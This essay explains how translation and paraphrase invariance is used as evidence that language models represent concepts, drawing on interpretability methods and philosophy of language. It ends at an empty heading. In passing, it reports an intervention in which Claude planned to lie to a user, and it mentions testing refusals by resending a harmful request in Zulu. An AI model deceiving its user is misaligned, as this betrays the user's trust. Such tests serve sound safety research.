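# Translation and paraphrase invariance as evidence that a model represents a concept

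## Concepts, surface forms and how model internals are read

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers often suggest that the models work with concepts, meaning that they have internal states that stand for things like deception, California, or a mistake in code. A common way to check is to change a text's surface form (its words, language, script, word order or layout) while keeping its meaning, usually by translating or paraphrasing it, and see whether the model responds as it did before. If it does, to some stated degree, researchers call this invariance.

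Suppose a researcher gives a model the sentence "He lied to his sister and betrayed her trust", and a previously inactive detector inside the model, labelled "deception and betrayal", jumps to a high value. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used detectors with this label, "deception and manipulation" and others, taken from a public collection in which software had assigned the labels automatically. The detector might track deception, but it might just as well track the words "lied", "betrayed" and "trust", which English writers tend to use together when writing about deception. A detector for those words would have ended up with the same label.

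Translating the sentence may help to find out. In Finnish it becomes *Hän valehteli siskolleen ja petti tämän luottamuksen*, which contains no English words. If the detector's reading jumps again, English vocabulary is very unlikely to be the reason. However, the translation shifts the meaning a little, because the Finnish pronoun *hän* covers both "he" and "she", and a model may be able to pass the test without a concept of deception.

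### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "betrayed" might become "betray" and "ed". It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every position, using the lists at earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next.

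An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, such as the few thousand numbers at the token "trust" after layer 20. An English sentence and its Finnish translation enter the model as almost entirely different lists. So if their activations at some later layer resemble each other in a way that those of unrelated sentences do not, the model's layers produced that resemblance.

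### Features and sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because most respond in several unrelated contexts. Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that models store meaningful properties as directions in the space of activations, which are patterns across all the numbers. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to a recognisable property of the text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

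They found it with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and a dictionary of $F$ features, the SAE computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the attempt to rebuild the activation; training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ along with the directions. It does so by minimising

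$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term grows when the rebuilt list is inaccurate, and the right-hand term grows with the total activity of the features, so the SAE does best when a few features account for most of the activation. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals.

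*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that manipulating features cannot change whatever the SAE leaves out. If a deception feature does not activate on the Finnish sentence, that is weak evidence that the model has no state for deception in Finnish, because the SAE may have failed to reconstruct that state or may represent it as a separate feature.

An SAE is trained without concept labels. Afterwards, a person or, more often, another language model labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that these labels give a false sense of security, because the bridge feature is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues accept that weak activity is less specific, but they expect it to carry little meaning and note that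 strong activity has the most effect on the model's behaviour. Their answer is reasonable for clear examples on which the feature is fully active, but it helps less with a translated sentence on which the feature reaches a third of its English value. A claim of invariance should therefore state how much of the feature's activity is preserved.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer alternative to SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If a description mentions deception, the activation may represent the concept or only particular wording, and the same uncertainty applies to an SAE feature labeled "deception".

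### Probes and interventions

A probe starts from the other end, with a property that the researcher has already chosen. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains the method simply: researchers train a separate classifier that takes activations as input and makes a prediction. To build a probe for truth, one might run a thousand statements through a model, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Peru"), save the activation at the last token of each, and fit a formula such as

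$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are all that the probe learns. If it then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that went along with truth in the thousand examples, in a form that a very simple rule can extract. Whether the model draws on that information is another matter. The probe is the researcher's own instrument and plays no part in what the model writes.

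Testing whether an activation or feature affects a model's output requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes it while the model is running and observes the result. Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy and discreetness at five times its highest observed value, and Claude, which had a scratchpad for thinking out loud, used it to plan to lie to the user. Researchers can also lower a feature's value to see what the model stops doing. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model that summarises *Othello* should have some state for deception, so finding that state would not show that the model deceives anyone.

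### A working definition

Those tools give "represents a concept" a meaning that one can test. On a modest reading, a model represents a concept if it has an internal state that

- (a) responds to the content across its surface forms,
- (b) tells that content from others, including content that looks much the same on the page, and
- (c) is one the model uses in producing its output.

The first two requirements appear together, in mathematical form, in work on paraphrase. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, take two paraphrases $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a text $x_3$ with another meaning, write $\Phi(x)$ for a summary of the model's activations on a text, and require

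$$\Phi(x_1)\approx\Phi(x_2), \qquad \Phi(x_1)\not\approx\Phi(x_3)$$

The right-hand condition, discrimination, rules out a state that is the same for every text. Not every definition includes it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires that a part of the model be active on instances of the concept, and that removing or altering the part change the role the concept plays in the prediction. Taken literally, these requirements are surely too weak, because the network as a whole meets them for every concept it handles.

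Fields differ most on whether a system must use a state for that state to count as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find that some researchers count any state that carries information about something, some require the information to be useful or in a usable format, and others require the system to actually use it. They don't choose among these notions, because different projects need different ones. Under the loosest, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. That notion is too weak for the deception detector, where the concern is usually what the model will go on to write.

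Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents only the streets, because a driver's behaviour depends on the information about streets and not on the information about ink. Yetman's account has four conditions: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal part in the behaviour. "Robust" here means insensitive to small changes in the circumstances, so the third condition already requires a form of invariance in behaviour.

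A feature for errors in code, also from Templeton and colleagues, illustrates the three requirements. The feature was active on a Python function in which "right" was misspelled as "rihgt", and on the same typo in C and Scheme, which is evidence for (a). To check whether the feature detected misspellings in general, they put "rihgt" into walking directions in ordinary English, and the feature was inactive. The walking directions are a near-miss control, a text close to the target that lacks the concept under test, and this result is evidence for (b). For (c), they forced the feature to a high value on a program with no mistakes, and the model produced an error message.

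They also distinguish two measurements, specificity and sensitivity, which correspond roughly to (b) and (a). Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity because it is difficult to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. This partly explains the appeal of translation, which provides a new text with the same content in each language without the researcher having to invent any.

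### What philosophers ask for beyond this

Many philosophers would find the working definition thin. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe three main views of what a concept is: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing certain inferences about cats), or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The working definition takes its internal state from the mental-representation view and its requirement of discrimination from the ability view, but it leaves out most of the inferences that the ability view includes.

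Jerry Fodor, who defended the mental-representation view, set five conditions for concepts, which Lovering and Pavlick (2022) quote and turn into tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. The conditions are that concepts function as mental causes and effects, that they apply to things in the world, that they are constituents of thoughts and of one another, that quite a lot of them are learned, and that they are public, so two people can have literally the same one. These conditions mainly add requirements about structure and sharing. "Grey car" has to contain "car" as a part and take its meaning from its parts, and the model's concept has to be the same as ours, not merely similar. To test for structure, Lovering and Pavlick use images that combine a layout, a shape and a type of outline, delete one of these from a network's internal state, and check whether the others remain.

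Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It holds that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". For example, a person who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must be able to think that John is sad. Translating "He lied to his sister" does not test this ability to recombine concepts, because the translation keeps the same people in the same roles. Philosophers dispute how far the constraint reaches, and *The generality of particular thought* rejects a strong version in favour of a weaker one.

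Yetman and the philosopher Harding also disagree about whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding's criteria, which Yetman discusses, require that a state be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. On that view, a deception feature that activates on an honest sentence misrepresents it, which a mere correlation could not do. Yetman leaves the requirement out, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still be useful. For example, a map that is accurate only about the highways works for a driver who stays on them. The working definition does not require the capacity for error either, but testing for discrimination comes close, because a test with near-miss controls counts responses to the wrong texts against the feature.

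### Where researchers use the test

Researchers apply the test in three settings, and what they observe differs between them.

- Reading internals: Templeton and colleagues gave their model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and looked at the bridge feature.
- Judging capabilities: an examiner rewords a mathematics problem that a model has solved, or puts it into Swahili, and checks whether the model still solves it.
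- Checking that refusals generalize: a safety tester takes a request that a model refuses in English, such as one for instructions to make methamphetamine, and sends it again in Zulu.

Researchers who read a model's internals examine its internal state directly. Tests of capabilities and refusals usually record only what the model writes, so claiming from them that the model represents a concept requires a further inference. The same answer in two languages can come from one shared internal state or from two separate states that happen to agree.

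## The argument from invariance to concepts

Getting from "the feature was also active on the Finnish sentence" to "the model represents deception" takes several premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The change alters the surface form of the text and keeps its meaning.
2. The model's state or behaviour stays the same, to a stated degree.
3. The state or behaviour does change when the meaning changes.
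4. No rival explanation accounts for the sameness.
5. The model uses the state in producing its output.

Conclusion: the model represents the concept.

Every premise except premise 4 restates the working definition. The argument needs premise 4 because researchers test only some of the possible texts, and a state can meet the definition on all the texts they test for a reason unrelated to the concept.

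A bare translation test supports premise 2 and very little else. The researcher translates a sentence, runs both versions through the model and compares the results. Premise 1 rests on trust in the translator and is seldom exactly true, as with the Finnish *hän*. Premise 3 needs a text with a different meaning, which the test does not include. The test partly supports premise 4 by ruling out explanations that depend on the original's vocabulary, but others remain. Premise 5 needs evidence that an activation affects what the model writes, and reading the activation in two languages does not provide it. When the test compares answers instead, some state must have produced them, but the test does not identify which.

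A system can satisfy premise 2 and do badly on premise 3. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of activations lost little when another model reworded them, but they scored higher than versions with one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time (chance would be 50 per cent).

Premise 5 can also fail, even for features that pass a demanding version of premise 2. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, for features that become active when the model is about to translate something. They searched in four settings with different combinations of languages, including one without English (Chinese into Japanese, with the instruction in Chinese). In each model, 22 features turned up in all four settings. The researchers then zeroed or doubled each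 feature while the model translated, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. One feature per model behaved as a switch for translation should, since doubling it improved the translations and zeroing it made them worse in nearly all of 23 settings. Most of the others had small effects, or effects that changed sign between settings. Zeroing one feature in Gemma 3 lowered the COMET score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also made the translations worse. The model evidently relies on that feature for something, but it is not a switch for translation.

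Dasgupta and colleagues had a more encouraging result with paraphrases. In nine models, they isolated the part of an activation that is stable under rewording and replaced it with the same part taken from another text. When the other text was a paraphrase, the model's next-token predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was between 0.03 and 0.05. When the other text was a related question with a different meaning, such as one about France's currency instead of its official language, the divergence was between 0.34 and 0.43. This is direct evidence for premise 5, although the texts were synthetic and the experiment did not cover translation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends leaving the equivalent check for translation until last. It would first identify what varies (language, script, tense,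 meaning or discourse role), and finally test whether intervening on a matched feature has the predicted effect across languages.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let $f$ be whatever the researcher measures on a text $x$: an activation, the value of one feature, or an answer. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a stated set of changes, such as translation into Finnish and into Korean, and let $d$ be a way of measuring how far apart two results are. Then $f$ is invariant under $\mathcal{T}$, to degree $\varepsilon$, if

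$$d\big(f(T(x)),\, f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

and for every text $x$ in the test. More loosely, $f(T(x)) \approx f(x)$.

A claim of invariance is therefore incomplete until it specifies $f$, $\mathcal{T}$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$, and changing any of them can reverse the result. Suppose $f$ is the probability a model assigns to the whole text. "He lied to his sister" is a much more common sentence than "He told his sister an untruth", so a good model should give it a higher probability, however well it represents deception. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect paraphrases to receive similar probabilities. Failing an invariance test on this measure is therefore not a fault in the model. The choice of $\mathcal{T}$ also matters, because a feature may be invariant under translation into French and German but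 not into Zulu.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is awkward for activations, because a distance between two lists of several thousand numbers means little without a yardstick. Dasgupta and colleagues use changes of meaning as the yardstick. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the space of activations, their ratio is equivalent to

$$\lambda(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\text{average of } (\mathbf{v}\cdot\Delta_{\text{meaning}})^2}{\text{average of } (\mathbf{v}\cdot\Delta_{\text{form}})^2}$$

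where $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ is the difference between the activations on a text and on a paraphrase of it, and $\Delta_{\text{meaning}}$ is the difference between the activations on the text and on one with another meaning. A direction with a ratio of 1 moves as much when someone rewords the text as when someone changes what it is about. A high ratio is evidence for premises 2 and 3 together. A direction along which nothing ever moves would be perfectly invariant, but its ratio would be zero, because Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable.

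Some outputs ought to change when the surface form does. If someone asks a model in English how many legs a spider has, the right answer is "eight", and if they ask in Finnish, it is *kahdeksan*. An output that changes in step with the input in this way is equivariant:

$$f(T(x)) \approx T'(f(x))$$

Here $T'$ is the change in the output that corresponds to the change $T$ in the input. In the spider example, both are translation from English into Finnish. Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ does not change the output.

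When a model answers "eight" in English and *kahdeksan* in Finnish, the word it writes is equivariant under translation and the correctness of its answer is invariant, so the result depends on which of the two is measured. The distinction also matters inside the model. The final activation determines the next token, so it has to differ between "eight" and *kahdeksan*, and that difference is not evidence against a shared concept. Translating a text into Finnish may also shift every activation by about the same amount, along a direction that marks the language, without changing the value of the deception feature. The activation as a whole would then be equivariant and the feature invariant.

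### Rival explanations

Nobody can exclude every alternative, so in practice premise 4 means checking the likely ones. The simplest is a state that responds to everything. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on a sentence about a lying brother and on its translations into Finnish, Swahili and Korean, but nobody tests it on unrelated text, such as a pancake recipe. If it would also be active on the recipe, perhaps because it responds to the full stop at the end of any sentence, then the translations are no evidence of a concept.

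A feature may also respond to a cue that survives translation. For example, a German version of "Marcus Webb took £40,000 from his clients' accounts and told them that the market had fallen" keeps the name, the sum of money, the financial topic, the gloomy tone and the approximate length. A feature that responds to any one of these will pass the translation test. A suitable near-miss control would be "Marcus Webb lost £40,000 of his clients' money when the market fell, and he told them so," which keeps all of these cues but removes the deception.

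A model could also pass an invariance test by converting its inputs into one standard wording. Its early layers might produce much the same state for the Finnish *petti* as for the English "betrayed", and a detector for the English word in a later layer would respond to both. The sentence "His accent betrayed his Glasgow childhood" would expose such a detector, which would respond to the word even though the sentence describes no deception. Researchers disagree about how far models convert other languages into English. It is also unclear whether every conversion should count against a concept, because a shared internal form that ignores wording is close to what the working definition requires.

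Separate storage is harder to detect from a model's outputs alone. Suppose the training data included the English and Welsh versions of a town council's website, both of which give 1931 as the year the town's bridge opened. The model will answer "1931" in either language, whether it has one record of the bridge or two unconnected ones. Training it further on a corrected English page that gives 1934 would help to distinguish these cases. If the model then answers "1934" in English but still "1931" in Welsh, it probably has two records. Contamination raises the same difficulty for benchmarks, because the training data may include the test questions in several languages.

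In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the limiting case of separate storage, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. A typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing all the strings that read as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but on Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

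If the programmers also list conversations in Finnish, Korean and Zulu, the machine will pass any invariance test based only on behaviour. It will pass near-miss tests too. So no set of questions and answers, however long, can establish the argument's conclusion by logic alone.

The obvious objection is that the machine is impossibly large. Block assumes, admitting that the figure is arbitrary, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour of conversation might use a hundred of them, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is against a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies. Others reject the argument itself. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) maintains that no memorizing machine could pass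 the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism* contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Unlike Block, researchers who test a real model need to know what is likely, so size matters a great deal. On Block's figure, a model with a trillion weights would have to store a thousand sentences per weight just to cover single sentences in one language, so it cannot hold a complete table. A partial table is quite plausible, since the model could easily have stored famous quotations, common trivia and old exam questions in several languages. Sentences that nobody has written before are therefore more useful in a test than familiar ones.

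The last rival explanation is selection, where the search for features produces the apparent invariance. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features, each active on one text in a hundred for reasons unrelated to deception. A researcher runs an English sentence about lying and its Finnish translation through the model, and keeps every feature that is active on both. If the features respond independently to the two texts, about ten will be active on both by chance (100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100). All ten pass the translation test because the researcher kept only features that passed it. Testing them on a third language not used in the search would eliminate nearly all of them.

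In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took this precaution with real features. Karne picked features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, kept those whose automatic labels described content, and then tested them on the same sentences in Serbian. The features failed to activate on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. Karne acknowledges that part of this gap arises because an English rewording is closer to one of the texts used for selection. Still, these features seem to depend more on the language of the text than their performance on English and Russian suggested.

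### How much a test is worth

A single test rarely settles whether one of these rivals is true, so it makes more sense to ask how far the result should shift a researcher's confidence. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, it is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H)}{\Pr(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on $H$ before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means that the test was a waste of time. The same calculation works for comparing two specific hypotheses, with the rival in place of "not $H$".

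The feature that was active on "He lied to his sister and betrayed her trust" could respond to deception, to English keywords such as "lied" and "trust", or to the topic of family quarrels. If these are the only hypotheses, a researcher with no reason to prefer any of them gives each a probability of 1/3. The researcher then tests the Finnish translation, which activates the feature, and a near-miss control, "He told his sister the truth, and it cost him her trust", which does not. The probabilities of these results in the table are invented for illustration.

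| | Concept | English keyword | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of being active on the translation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the translation | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Chance of being inactive on the near-miss | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both tests | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

To update the probabilities, the researcher multiplies each one by the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the three to add up to 1. After the translation, for example, the probability of the concept hypothesis is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or 0.47. The near-miss result has a chance of 0.5 under the keyword hypothesis because the control contains "trust" but not "lied", and a keyword detector might respond to either.

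The translation all but eliminated the keyword hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the concept hypothesis. It didn't distinguish concept from topic (a ratio of 1), because translating a sentence about a family quarrel into Finnish doesn't change its topic. The near-miss did, with a ratio of 8 to 1 against the topic hypothesis. If the feature had been inactive on the Finnish sentence, the probability of the keyword hypothesis would have risen to 0.82, so a failure of invariance can also be informative.

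The answer depends heavily on which rival hypotheses the researcher considers. If the researcher had not considered the topic hypothesis, the other two would have started at 1/2 each, and the same translation result alone would have raised the probability of the concept hypothesis to 0.9 instead of 0.47. Much of the apparent strength of translation tests probably comes from comparing the concept hypothesis only with the keyword hypothesis.

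### Why ten translations are not ten tests

Now suppose the researcher asks the same translation system for translations into nine more languages, and the feature is active on every one. Ten successes look far more convincing than one. Philosophers of science call the reasoning behind this impression robustness analysis. William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gives the classic account of it.

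Wimsatt describes four steps: analyse a variety of independent ways of deriving or measuring something, look for what stays the same across them, determine the conditions under which it does, and explain any failures. The attraction is a simple piece of arithmetic. If each of $m$ independent methods goes wrong with probability $p_0$, then they all go wrong together with probability

$$p_0^{\,m}$$

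For ten methods that each fail one time in ten, that is one chance in ten billion.

Wimsatt's argument requires at least partial independence, and he warns that robustness is illusory when researchers wrongly presume it. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts between groups of organisms and not only between individuals. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models, built by biologists with differing sympathies, implied that group selection could rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which it mattered a great deal, and went back to the models to find out why they had implied otherwise. He found five false assumptions common among them, each counting against group selection. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions and five models contained all of them, so in effect the models repeated much of the same mistake.

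Ten translations by one system have a similar problem, because they share a source sentence and a translator. If the system translates "the boy cried wolf" word for word, all ten versions may lose the meaning of a false alarm, and ten inactive readings would reflect one error. Active readings can also share a cause. Suppose the table's 0.1 chance that a keyword detector is active on a translation comes entirely from the possibility that the system habitually leaves awkward English words untranslated. A system with this habit will do so in all ten languages, so on the keyword hypothesis ten active readings are as probable as one. The likelihood ratio between concept and keyword is therefore at most 9, whereas ten independent tests would give $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

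Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, work out exactly when such multiplication is legitimate. The ratio for two pieces of evidence together is the product of their separate ratios,

$$\text{LR}_{E_1 \& E_2} = \text{LR}_{E_1} \times \text{LR}_{E_2},$$

if they are independent of each other given that the hypothesis is true, and also given that it is false. Their cautionary tale is the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found in bacteria. They saw it with several preservation techniques and under both light and electron microscopes, but the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists now think that the structure was an artefact.

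Using unrelated instruments does not guarantee independence either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla. Sixty per cent of the La Jolla suspects are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent of the other suspects for each trait. A blond hair at the scene is therefore evidence that the murderer came from La Jolla, and so is type A blood. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together are evidence that the murderer came from elsewhere.

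Other philosophers doubt that independence is the right requirement. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, reports an early objection by Orzack and Sober, that models which share a core assumption cannot be independent, and extends it to experiments. In his main example, Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water in 1827. Brown tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the original grains as the cause, and then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments had almost everything in common, so a flaw in one would often have been a flaw in the rest. They were still persuasive, because each new one could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a further test is worth running because it can do this, however similar it is to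 the earlier tests in other ways.

The invented numbers in the table show this. Suppose the second translation is as independent as possible, by another translator into an unrelated language, with the same chances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. It multiplies the odds on the concept by only 1.1, while the near-miss control, run at the same point, multiplies them by 5.7. If the feature does not respond to deception, its success in Finnish makes it likely that it responds to the topic, so it should succeed in Korean too. No number of further translations can raise the probability of the concept hypothesis above one half, because each result is equally likely under the concept and topic hypotheses.

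Despite Schupbach's criticism, Stegenga and Menon defend their two conditions as a sound account of one kind of independent evidence. They agree, though, that the conditions justify only a modest gain in confidence and that scientists will often be unable to tell whether they hold. In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), Margherita Harris argues that the independence one well-known defence of robustness relies on is unfeasible. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's alternative. But both papers concern agreement among theoretical models, while a translation test is an experiment, which makes it much closer to Brown's case.

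*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also relies on robustness. It tests whether models can follow the rules of small invented languages. One group of rules requires about twenty sentences of story in an unusual vocabulary, to check whether exposure to the prompt alone could explain the output. Another requires an irrelevant extra verb, to check whether a model can override what usually sounds plausible. The paper concedes that success on any single rule may have another explanation, and argues instead from the agreement of qualitatively different tests. By Schupbach's standard, this strategy is reasonable to the extent that the tests eliminate different rival explanations, as these two seem designed to do. In the deception example, a researcher with time for ten more texts would learn more from one more translation and nine varied near-misses, some in Finnish, than from translations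 into ten more languages.

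## Which changes of wording keep the meaning

Premise 1 of the argument is that translating or rewording a text changes its surface form but not its meaning. If the meaning also changes, a model may be right to respond differently, and giving the same response may mean it missed the change. Philosophers of language disagree about whether translation keeps meaning, and even about whether there is any fact about which translation is correct. Their examples help identify rewordings that an invariance test should avoid.

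### The translation test in philosophy

In 1950 the logician Alonzo Church used translation as a test in a reply to Rudolf Carnap. They disagreed about what a sentence such as "Columbus believed that the world is round" is about. One natural answer is that it relates Columbus to a proposition, an abstract object that speakers of any language can believe. Carnap instead analysed it in terms of a sentence, roughly as "Columbus was disposed to assent to the English sentence 'The world is round'". He counted this as true because Columbus would have assented to a Spanish sentence with the same meaning.

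The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Church's objection in its entry on him. In steps, it is:

1. Suppose that Carnap's version means the same as the original.
2. Translate both into German. The original becomes *Columbus glaubte, dass die Welt rund ist*. Carnap's version becomes *Columbus war bereit, den englischen Satz "The world is round" zu bejahen*. The quoted words stay in English because the sentence is about those words.
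3. If two sentences mean the same, so do their translations.
4. These translations do not mean the same. A German who knows no English learns from the first what Columbus believed, and from the second only that he would have assented to some foreign words.
5. So Carnap's version does not mean the same as the original.

Seymour (1992) calls this "Langford and Church's translation test", after the philosopher C. H. Langford, and lists it among several objections to theories on which people believe sentences. Church did not think translation was essential to the point. Carnap's version leaves out the information that "The world is round" means in English that the world is round. English readers supply this without noticing, but readers of the German translation cannot.

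Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, replies that step 4 confuses what a sentence refers to with what it conveys to a listener. Suppose two fluent English speakers hear "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'", and only one knows Italian. The sentence refers to the same things for both, but only the Italian speaker learns that Pierre said snow is white. Listeners can therefore learn different things from a sentence even when its reference is the same for each of them, so the German reader's ignorance does not refute Carnap. The reply works against step 4, but a drawback of Felappi's account is that a belief report never refers to what the person believes, and listeners get the content only because they happen to understand the sentence inside it.

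Quoted words are hard to translate. If a Finnish translator leaves "betrayed" in English in the sentence "The word 'betrayed' has eight letters," the translation still contains the keyword that the test was supposed to remove. If the translator replaces it with *petti*, the sentence becomes false. Puns, rhymes and questions about spelling cause the same difficulty, so they are poor material for translation tests.

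Church's argument cannot support premise 1, because step 3 already relies on the assumption that translation keeps meaning. The argument also requires that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This holds for exact sameness of meaning but not for the approximate sameness that translators achieve, because small losses can add up along a chain of rewordings.

### Is there a fact about which translation is right?

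The philosopher W. V. O. Quine questioned the assumption itself. He imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and checks by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The speaker agrees for a rabbit of another colour and disagrees for an owl. But a second linguist might translate the same word as "There's an undetached rabbit part" or "There's a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts and a brief stage in its life, so every answer that supports the first translation supports either alternative equally well.

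The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine's claim is about meaning itself, not a lack of evidence. He holds that linguistic meaning consists only of what shows in observable behaviour. Since that behaviour fits several incompatible translations, he concludes that no fact makes one of them correct.

If Quine is right, the two linguists could run the same invariance test and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a feature labelled "rabbit" is active on "There's a rabbit" and inactive on "Gavagai". The linguist who translates "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit" will report a failure of invariance. The other will report successful discrimination, because under their translation the two texts differ in meaning. Whether two texts have the same meaning would then depend on the choice of translation, so sameness of meaning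 could not be a neutral standard for the test.

McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, replies to Quine that we can tell what speakers refer to just as we can tell the grammatical form of what they say, and that this is why we manage to translate foreign languages. Quine could answer that people can translate successfully even if several translations would work equally well. McGinn also argues that Quine's considerations do not extend to colour words or the language of mathematics, so the doctrine is only that some translation is indeterminate. Raatikainen, in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, observes that no reply has won wide acceptance and that philosophers do not even agree on what the thesis is.

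An invariance test can rely on a kind of sameness that Quine accepts. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him denying that likeness of meaning has a determinate answer "except insofar as the answer is settled in principle by people's speech dispositions". He also grants that "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" match as whole sentences, because the same circumstances prompt speakers to agree to each. A researcher can therefore restate premise 1 as a claim about speakers: a change keeps the meaning if people competent in both wordings would accept and reject them in the same circumstances. This criterion is not neutral in Quine's sense, since it relies on how a community speaks, but anyone can check it by asking bilinguals. It works best for sentences about things in plain view, and is a looser guide for sentences like "He betrayed her trust", which bilinguals cannot check just by looking.

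The restated premise does not resolve one of Quine's doubts. A feature that is active on "There's a rabbit" in twenty languages could equally well be labeled "undetached rabbit parts", and testing more translations will not show which label is right. This hardly matters for most purposes, because the two labels predict nearly the same activity.

### Names for the same thing

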